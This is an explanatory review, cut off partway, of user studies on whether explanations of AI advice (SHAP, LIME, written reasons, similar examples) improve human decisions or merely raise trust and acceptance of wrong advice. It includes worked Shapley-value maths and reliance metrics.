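# User studies in which explanations of AI decisions raise trust whether or not the AI is right

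## What explanations of AI decisions are and how trust in them is measured

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision, for example on a loan, a job application or a diagnosis. An explanation is anything the system shows that person as the reason for its output, such as highlighted words, a score for each input, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of prose. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops these explanations. Much of its purpose is oversight. People can correct a model's mistakes only if they notice them, and seeing the model's reasons might help. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used explanation method SHAP, states that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust".

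Researchers have since tested this claim on people. In many of their experiments, explanations raised trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. How much such a result means depends on what the participants saw and what the experimenters counted as trust.

### The basic experiment

Participants decide a series of cases themselves, each with advice from an AI system. Some participants, chosen at random, also see an explanation. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can count how often participants followed the advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

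In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 real listings, with photographs and specifications, and saw a verdict on each from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers. The experimenters chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants also read a short explanation written by the model.

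In the used-car study, the advice appeared together with the case, so a participant who agreed with the AI may have reached the same answer unaided. Other experimenters ask for a decision first, then show the advice and let the participant revise, so they can see whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people can anchor on their first guess, and that much real work with AI advice doesn't involve making one.

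### Kinds of explanation

The simplest way to explain a decision about a text is to highlight the words that mattered. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) did this with beer reviews that a logistic regression model had classified as positive or negative. Such a model learns a weight for every word, so the experimenters could find and colour the most influential words. This highlighting displays a feature attribution, which scores each input feature's contribution to one prediction.

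The weights of a deep neural network cannot be read in this way, so its users need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One such method, LIME, makes many slight variations of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs. The linear model's weights are the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original.

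LIME and SHAP both yield an explanation of the same additive form, which *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) gives as

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j z'_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_j$ is the feature's score, and $\phi_0$ is a baseline, the output with no feature known. What separates the two methods is where the scores come from. SHAP takes them from the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game fairly among its players. The features are the players, and the proceeds are the gap between the baseline and the prediction. Write $N$ for the set of all features and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is then

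$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all possible orderings.

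Suppose a model estimates the price of a used car, in thousands of euros, from its mileage and age. For one car, the expected output is 10 with neither feature known, 14 with only the mileage, 12 with only the age, and 20 with both. Mileage contributes 14 − 10 = 4 if it is added first and 20 − 12 = 8 if it is added after age, so its score is the average, 6. Age contributes 2 or 6 depending on the order, so its score is 4. The baseline of 10 and the two scores sum to 20, the model's prediction.

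Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They also require missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, its score does not fall). *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates their theorem that, among additive attributions, only the Shapley value has all three properties. These properties do not make the scores easy to interpret. In the example, mileage alone adds 4 and age alone adds 2. The other 4 of the total rise of 10 come from the combination of the two features, and the Shapley rule splits them evenly. Someone who sees only "mileage 6, age 4" cannot tell that the features interact.

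Exact Shapley values are also difficult to compute. Two features form four subsets, but twenty form more than a million, and the computation is in general NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as the number of features grows. SHAP therefore approximates the values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose version does this by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. A used car's mileage and age, for example, are not independent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys the alternatives, such as sampling combinations of features and using shortcuts for particular types of model.

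A generalized additive model, or GAM, makes all of this unnecessary. It predicts by summing one curve per input feature, so its user can plot and inspect each curve. A GAM for car prices would have one curve for mileage and another for age, but in its basic form it could not represent the extra 4 that the two produce together. This restriction is often mild in practice. Kaur, Nori and colleagues note in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study of data scientists using such tools, that GAMs can be as accurate as more complex models.

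Written explanations suit tasks where highlighting words does not work. Bansal and colleagues wrote out reasons in sentences for questions from a law-school admission test, because highlighting cannot show that two statements contradict each other. Language models have made written explanations easy to produce, and GPT-5.1 wrote all the explanations in the used-car study.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

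Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. A GAM's curves are faithful because they are the model itself. A post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, so the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Kaur and colleagues cite, argues against using post-hoc methods when the stakes are high.

An explanation written in prose need not describe how the AI reached its decision. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. To produce one kind of explanation, the experimenters gave ChatGPT a review and a verdict and asked for a reason in under 50 words. A fluent model can write a reason for either verdict. The reason may be sensible, but nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation that produced the verdict.

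Researchers have not always distinguished plausibility from faithfulness when they evaluate a method. In support of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) reported user studies in which its scores agreed with human intuition better than those of several existing methods. Agreement with intuition is evidence of plausibility, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if the model works the way people expect. A model that relies on an irrelevant detail of its data does not work that way, so a faithful explanation of it should look odd.

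Participants in a typical experiment see the case, the advice and the explanation but have no access to the model, so they can judge only whether the explanation is plausible. Even if they knew that it was faithful to the model's reasoning, they would still have to judge whether the advice was right, because an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer.

### Stated trust and behaviour

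Experimenters measure trust through questionnaires, which capture a person's attitude towards the system as a whole, or through behaviour. The behavioural measure is the acceptance rate, the share of AI outputs that a person goes along with, which experimenters can count separately for right and wrong outputs. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for relying on advice. For example, people may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, or overrule one they trust because they are confident in their own judgement.

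How much people say they rely on an AI is loosely correlated with how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation was 0.425, and stated reliance explained 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. Stated reliance was even more weakly correlated with actual use of the explanations, at 0.26. Higher questionnaire scores for explained advice are therefore weak evidence that people follow it more, and they don't measure whether people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

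Some studies use "reliance" to mean the attitude. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chat interface built on a language model with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, and measures "intended reliance", a participant's stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. This choice was reasonable because the dashboard contained no AI whose recommendations participants could accept, but the results should not be compared directly with acceptance rates.

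Among behavioural measures, overreliance means accepting AI outputs that are wrong, and appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, though these definitions are not settled in practice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, selected from 729 search results. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported some form of overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. Twenty recruited crowd workers or other lay people, and seven used a simulated AI.

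The 22 studies also use three competing views of what to count. The traditional view is based on the final decision and the advice. The appropriateness view includes only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The dominance view is based on whether the technology's influence did good or harm. The table shows the names that Raees and Papangelis record for four sequences of events.

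| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

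In the second row, a person drops a mistake because the AI was right, which counts as appropriate reliance on one view and as a kind of over-reliance on another. The review is also inconsistent about what over-reliance means. Its comparison of the views includes every final acceptance of wrong advice, as the table shows, but its list of formulas includes only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. For example, a participant who receives 100 pieces of wrong advice might already have made the same mistake in 30 cases and change a right answer to match the AI in 20 more. She over-relied 50 times by the first count and 20 times by the second. The formula then divides by all cases of initial disagreement, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not give the 20 as a share of the wrong advice.

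Ten of the 22 studies use one or both of two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps their initial answer, out of those where that answer was right and the AI was wrong. On a yes/no question, RAIR is the rate at which people accept right advice they initially disagreed with, and 1 − RSR is the same rate for wrong advice.

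An explanation can improve RAIR and worsen RSR, so reporting only RAIR can make it look like a success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to a higher RAIR than feature scores did, and a lower RSR than no explanation did. The sizes of these differences are very uncertain (the fall in RSR could be anything from 1.0% to 24.6%), and the two comparisons have different baselines. But we would expect this pattern if examples make people more willing to switch to the AI's advice, whether or not the advice is right.

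### Why accuracy can mislead

Explanations are meant to improve decisions, so trust can also be judged by the accuracy of the decisions people make with the AI. The highest standard is complementary performance, in which the human-AI team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the team be more accurate than the AI. In small samples, a team can meet this standard by luck. In their example, an AI is right on 7 of 10 decisions and a person accepts 7 of the 10 at random. That team is more accurate than the AI 18.3% of the time.

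There is a deeper trouble with accuracy, and it does not go away in large samples. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $a_c$ the acceptance rate for right (correct) advice and $a_w$ the acceptance rate for wrong advice. On a yes/no question, anyone who rejects wrong advice thereby gives the right answer. A person can then be right by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, and the team's accuracy is

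$$A = p\,a_c + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

Now add an explanation that makes people more agreeable across the board, so that both acceptance rates rise by $\delta$. Accuracy becomes

$$p(a_c+\delta) + (1-p)(1-a_w-\delta) = A + (2p-1)\,\delta$$

If an explanation makes people follow right and wrong advice 5 percentage points more often each, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Accuracy doesn't change if the AI is right half the time, but rises by (0.84 − 0.16) × 5 = 3.4 points if the AI is right 84% of the time. This rise would look like an improvement in a study that reports only accuracy, even though people have become no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI is wrong more often than right, the same explanation would lower accuracy.

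Schoeffer and colleagues prove the special case in which people cannot distinguish right from wrong advice and so accept both equally often ($a_c = a_w$). As these people accept more advice, their expected accuracy rises linearly with slope $2p-1$, and it reaches the AI's own accuracy only when they accept everything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability of following the AI, and calculates the loss from following it too often or too seldom separately from the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

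What remains is to measure that ability to tell cases apart, and for a reviewer's acceptance the natural measure is the likelihood ratio $a_c/a_w$. It states how many times more likely a person is to accept right advice than wrong advice. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a_c}{a_w}$$

If the ratio is 1, knowing that a person accepted the advice doesn't change the odds that it is right. Unlike accuracy, the ratio does not automatically improve when the AI is good. For people who accept nearly everything, it needs to be reported with a second measure. Someone who accepts 99% of right advice and 90% of wrong advice has a ratio of only 1.1, but her rare refusals are very informative because she refuses wrong advice ten times as often as right advice.

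Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the model was right about 67% of the time and participants saw either static or interactive explanations. Their figures give a likelihood ratio (the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice) of about 0.97 with static explanations and 0.94 with interactive ones. Participants accepted wrong advice slightly more readily than right advice, so their agreement would not have helped an official check the model.

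The used-car experiment shows that the two measures can give different results on the same data. Mishra and colleagues equate appropriate reliance with the accuracy of the final decision, and by that standard their explanations worked, because accuracy rose from about 62.4% to 65.4%. Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, and acceptance of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%. The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, therefore rose from 1.17 to 1.20. The AI's verdicts had a 75% chance of being right. A verdict that a participant accepted had a 77.8% chance of being right if it came without an explanation, and 78.2% if it came with one. Participants' judgement may have improved slightly, since wrong advice made up only a quarter of the 3,840 decisions and the rise in its acceptance is correspondingly uncertain. But a participant who accepted every verdict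 would have scored 75%, higher than the average in any condition of the experiment.

In another part of the same study, accuracy rose while the likelihood ratio fell. Some participants also saw two partial verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. The experimenters had arranged the listings so that agreement between these verdicts did not indicate a right answer. Where the two agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Accuracy on those listings went up by 3.8 points, and the likelihood ratio dropped from 1.13 to 1.07.

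## Crowd experiments that compare AI advice with and without explanations

In the used-car experiment, a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored higher than the average participant. Many earlier experiments on explained advice had the same weakness, and Bansal and colleagues designed their 2021 study to avoid it. They first collected eight experiments in which people made decisions with an AI that explained itself. In none of the eight did the people and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Five of them look like this:

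| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2019) | 51.1% right | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2020) | 54.6% right | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% right | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of a meal | 46% right | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 | $232,000 |

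With an AI this accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their score, as the accuracy formula implies. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this pattern in Lai and Tan's 2019 results on fake hotel reviews, where explanations had made participants more willing to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong.

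The earlier gains still have value despite this criticism. Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, raising that person's accuracy from 51% to 75% is an improvement, even if the AI alone would have reached 87%.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues chose three tasks that crowd workers could do about as well as the AI. In two of them, participants judged whether reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions.

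The experimenters used the logistic regression model described earlier only in a pilot. For the main study, they further trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, for each task. They chose unambiguous reviews on which it was right 84% of the time, and it was right on 65% of the LSAT questions.

The experimenters recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants. Some worked alone. All the others saw the AI's answer together with its confidence, expressed as a percentage, and for one group that was all. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, in one of three designs:

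- an explanation of the AI's answer only, which for a review meant highlighting the words that counted most towards the verdict;
- an explanation of the two likeliest answers, so that a reader also saw the evidence against the AI's verdict;
- an adaptive explanation, which covered only the AI's answer when its confidence was high and both answers when its confidence was low.

LIME chose the words to highlight in the reviews, except in an additional version of the adaptive design, where one of the study's authors picked the most convincing phrase for each side. The experimenters found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so an author wrote them all. For right answers, the author shortened the explanation in the preparation book. The book did not explain the wrong answers, so the author made up a supporting argument for each in the same tone. The study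 calls these human-made explanations "expert". They set an upper limit on how good an explanation might look, but they don't describe anything RoBERTa computed.

Participants earned 5 cents for each review they judged correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. Always following the AI, which was right 84% of the time, was not enough to earn either bonus. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

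People working alone were right about the beer reviews 82% of the time in the main study. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which is better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, not significantly different from the group without explanations (p = .24). Given the size and spread of the two groups, the true effect of the explanations could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point. These explanations also made no significant difference on the book reviews (p = .22) or the LSAT questions (p = .64).

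Adaptive explanations did not significantly improve on confidence alone in any task, and highlights picked by an author did not significantly improve on those picked by LIME (p = .19 for beer, .43 for books). Participants still liked the human-made explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-made adaptive version rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence.

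Explanations barely changed total accuracy, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, participants who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the beer set, the AI was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8. A participant who accepted one more right verdict had to accept one more wrong verdict for their total to stay level. One of 42 is 2.4 percentage points and one of 8 is 12.5, so acceptance of wrong verdicts must have risen about five times as much as acceptance of right ones. As measured by the likelihood ratio, these participants' agreement with the AI therefore became weaker evidence that it was right.

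This split by the AI's correctness is the study's best-known finding, but it is less secure than the null result on total accuracy. Bansal and colleagues give no significance test for it. Hundreds of people judged the AI's mistakes, but those mistakes were on the same 8 reviews in each set or the same 7 LSAT questions, and people might have accepted other mistakes more or less often. The pilot, which used a different model, did show the same pattern.

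The result for book reviews was the opposite. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 points more accurate than the confidence-only group. The paper's account is that most of the AI's mistakes fell on reviews that people found easy, so participants saw it fail at something obvious and stopped listening to it. In a sample of participants' written comments, 30% of those who had judged book reviews said that they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the LSAT. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers. This account was developed after the results were known, so it needs its own test, but it is plausible that an explanation persuades people less when they can easily see the answer for themselves.

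Participants could also use the AI's confidence score, without any explanation, to judge when it was likely to be right. In both sets of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was above the median and on 18 of the 25 where it was below. Someone who followed the AI on the confident half and judged the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy of unassisted participants on beer reviews, would get about 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%, which is what the confidence-only group scored. This calculation assumes that people do as well on the reviews where the AI was less confident as on the others. Of the 90 participants whose comments mentioned the confidence score, 24 described a similar rule, saying that they trusted the AI above some threshold.

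Among the comments from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9% said that the highlights helped them skim the text, which saves time, but a study of accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.

### Confidence scores and explanations tested separately

Every assisted participant in that study saw a confidence score, so the study cannot show how an explanation affects someone who has only the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues had tested confidence and explanations separately a year earlier. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw eight facts about a person in the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main version of the task, each participant first gave an answer, then saw a machine learning model's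 prediction, and chose between the two if they differed.

In the first experiment, with 72 people, half of the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right on similar individuals. The experimenters included more uncertain cases than a random sample would contain, which lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 75%. Participants alone were right 65% of the time. Without this figure for similar individuals, participants chose the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. With it, they chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when its confidence was below 60%.

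A second experiment replaced the statement with a bar chart of Shapley values, with one bar for each fact about the person. Participants chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level, much like people who saw no explanation (p = .66). In theory, the chart can also show that a case is uncertain, because no bar may stand out, but participants did not respond to it that way. Only nine people saw the charts, and the two comparison groups had nine each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

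Even the confidence statement, which changed when people trusted the model, did not make their final answers more accurate. On a yes/no question, exactly one of the two is right whenever the person and the model disagree, so overruling the model improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. Participants in the income task were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, including the lowest, so distrusting it when it was unsure did not help them. On the beer reviews, the AI was right on only 72% of its low-confidence cases. People could probably do better than that alone, so knowing when to doubt the AI could improve their decisions.

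### Showing people how the model works

When Shapley values or LIME scores fail to help, the reason may be that they only approximate a complex model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled out this reason by using a model simple enough to show in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The experimenters preregistered the studies by recording their hypotheses before collecting data.

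Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The experimenters also varied whether the model used two features or eight, but they chose apartments for which both versions predicted the same rounded price, with one exception. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how they presented the model.

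In the first experiment, participants judged ten ordinary apartments from the Upper West Side of New York and then two odd ones. The odder one had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

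People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so seeing it helped them understand how the model worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula (p = .5). On the apartment with three bathrooms, participants who saw a formula corrected the model's error less than those who did not (p = .003). On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results.

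The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all 12 prices before they knew there would be a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Those who saw the formula corrected the large error about as well as the others (p = .85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. Making an estimate first may have led people to look properly at each apartment and notice the bathrooms. Or the guessing step may have caused the difference in the earlier experiments. People who knew the formula had accurately guessed that the model would predict a very high price, and that number may have raised their own estimates.

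The fourth experiment separated these reasons. It dropped the guessing step and showed half of the participants a red message on the odd apartments, stating that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the formula still corrected the errors less (p < .001 for each of two odd apartments), so the guessing step could not have been the whole cause. The message led people to depart further from the model's inflated prices, and among those who received it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

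The most likely reason is that the formula took up attention that would otherwise have gone to the apartment. The explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues seem to have made people more willing to agree in general, whereas the apartment formula did not bring people closer to the model on ordinary cases and did harm only where there was something to notice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers some direct evidence about attention, using an eye tracker to record where people looked as they worked on shift plans. When the AI's advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They welcomed the explanations but did not accept significantly more of the advice.

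The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the odd apartments, because it showed them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a model with hidden workings. Unlike their participants, who were trying to price an apartment, they were looking for a way to make the model fail.

### Preferring an explanation and deciding well with it

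Many evaluations of explanations never ask people to make the decision themselves. Some use a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the real one, and commonly have participants predict from the explanation what the AI will decide. Others ask people which explanation they prefer or trust. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either method predicts how people perform when they make the decision themselves.

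Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The experimenters simulated the AI and made it wrong on 6 of the 24. It gave two kinds of explanation: a set of four photographs of plates it treated as similar, and a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people learned the meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They predicted equally well whether the AI's explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients, but 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates. In the real task, a separate group made their own judgments of the meals. Of the 65 people who saw explained advice, 63% instead preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

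When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants answered correctly less often with ingredient lists (48%) than with similar plates (63%, p = .01). When it was right, the rates were close, at 81% and 78%. Because the question was yes/no, these figures imply that participants shown similar plates accepted 78% of right advice and 37% of wrong advice, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. With ingredient lists they accepted 81% and 52%, a ratio of 1.6. Someone choosing between the designs by questionnaire would have picked ingredient lists, even though participants' agreement with the AI was weaker evidence that it was right.

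Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. Participants had to study the explanations to do the proxy task, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding there. In the real task they could skip that work and accept the answer. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which made them engage with the explanations, 8 preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. This result is only suggestive because the sample was so small and consisted mainly of graduate students.

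In the same experiment, explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74% (p = .02), which is sometimes counted as a success for them. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, however, accuracy would rise by the same 6 points if people accepted both right and wrong advice 12 points more often. Explanations also raised stated trust, from 3.17 to 3.56 on a five-point scale.

Similar examples were much less helpful in a later experiment with birds. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* had 274 people name the species in 12 photographs using reference pictures. About half of the participants were psychology students, and a third came from Mechanical Turk. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12 photographs. Depending on the group, its suggestion came with no explanation, SHAP scores marked on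 the photograph, the two most similar images from the AI's training data, or those two images marked with SHAP scores.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Final accuracy | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Gave up a right answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.9% | 41.1% | 11.2% |
| Feature scores | 65.5% | 33.1% | 16.3% |
| Similar images | 65.4% | 49.0% | 20.7% |
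| Similar images with feature scores | 63.4% | 50.4% | 27.3% |

No kind of explanation produced better decisions than the AI's suggestion alone. People without an explanation were 3.7 times as likely to make a helpful change as a harmful one. In the three groups given explanations, the ratio was between 1.8 and 2.4. These ratios are rough because each participant disagreed with the AI only a handful of times, and the experimenters entered 50% for anyone who never did. The analysis was also exploratory, so researchers still need to predict the pattern in advance and confirm it in another study.

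In a proxy task, the same participants then guessed the AI's suggestion for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both similar images showed the species it had suggested, people who saw those images guessed its suggestion correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw only feature scores. Similar images made the AI's mistakes easier to predict, but they also led people to give up more right answers. As with the apartment formula, being able to predict the AI's suggestions did not keep people from believing the wrong ones.

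Similar images exposed the AI's mistakes about food but hid its mistakes about birds, partly because the studies made different comparisons. The meal study compared similar images with ingredient lists, while the bird study compared them with feature scores and with no explanation. The pictures themselves probably matter too. In one meal example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the mistake is easy to see when the churros appear beside a row of plates of fries. Photographs of the wrong bird may look very much like the right one, especially to a beginner, who may not see the mismatch that would reveal the error.

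### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have given mixed results. The closest to the earlier pattern is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which participants answered alone, then after seeing an AI prediction, then after seeing an explanation. The explanation did not improve accuracy further, but it raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 (p = .010). The experimenters found no significant difference between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. However, the test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

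Other studies found no such rise in confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about 208 people saw advice with an explanation of the verdict, with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or with neither. Their confidence in their decisions did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .65), and neither did how much they said they relied on the AI. As in the income task, the AI's stated certainty did affect participants, who were more confident when it was high. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) had already reported that AI advice made people slightly more confident and that adding an explanation made no further difference.

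Explanations can even lower agreement with the AI. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), people worked with an AI that forecasts how a business process will turn out, and made four decisions before and after seeing an explanation. Those who saw which features mattered most to the forecast agreed with the AI less afterwards, in both the high and low perceived accuracy groups. In one group of 29 participants, the average number of right decisions rose from 2.14 to 2.21 out of four, a gain of two decisions out of 116, which is too small to support a claim of benefit.

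*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. People judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately, and explanations modestly improved their judgements, most of all when they combined highlighting with written reasons. But the AI alone was right 80% of the time, and in most conditions people working with it scored lower than that. Bansal and colleagues had objected four years earlier to results like this, in which explanations help people but the AI does better alone.

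These studies fit the earlier finding that explanations add little accuracy beyond the advice itself. They give less support to the idea that explanations always raise trust. Confidence rose or stayed the same, depending on the study, and agreement fell in one.

### How far crowd experiments carry over to real decisions

Participants in these experiments had only a few cents at stake on each answer. That gave them good reason to accept a plausible answer and move on, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people would accept wrong advice when a mistake has serious consequences. The paper on the bird experiment cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people made more use of explanations when accuracy paid better. Raees and Papangelis warn that artificial tasks of little consequence may not represent real decisions, and they recommend testing people who would use the system.

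Crowd workers are not necessarily careless. Those who completed the LSAT task were a selected group, since only 35% of the people recruited passed the screening and finished. But they lacked expertise, which limits how much an explanation can help them. A highlighted word or a Shapley value can reveal a mistake only to someone who knows what the right reasons would look like. Participants had that knowledge for the reviews, but they could also read the whole text and decide in about 17 seconds, so an explanation could add little.

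Immediate feedback probably makes the results of these experiments too optimistic. Participants in the review and income tasks learned after each answer whether they and the AI had been right, and some used this to work out how far to trust it. A judge who follows an AI's advice on bail may wait months to learn whether it was good, and if she keeps the defendant in jail, she never finds out whether he would have come back for trial. If explanations failed to improve decisions even with constant feedback, there is no obvious reason they would do better without it.

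The AI systems were also simple. They included a linear regression, a model for census data, a small language model and, in the meal study, no real model. More capable systems make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are probably less obvious than those on the book reviews, where participants learned to ignore the AI. Each study also contained few mistakes to catch, with 8 in each set of reviews, 6 among the meals, 5 among the birds and 2 in each apartment experiment. In all but the income task, everyone judged the same cases. Recruiting more participants makes the estimates for those mistakes more precise, but it does not show how people would respond to other mistakes.

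## Experiments with empty, misleading or flawed explanations

The crowd experiments mostly compared advice with an explanation to advice without one, so they could not show what it was about an explanation that changed people's minds. People might respond to the reasons they read, or merely to the fact that there are reasons to read. To separate the two, some experimenters borrow the logic of a drug trial and give one group a placebo, an explanation with nothing in it. If $T$ stands for the average trust in each group, then

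$$T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{none}} = (T_{\text{empty}} - T_{\text{none}}) + (T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{empty}})$$

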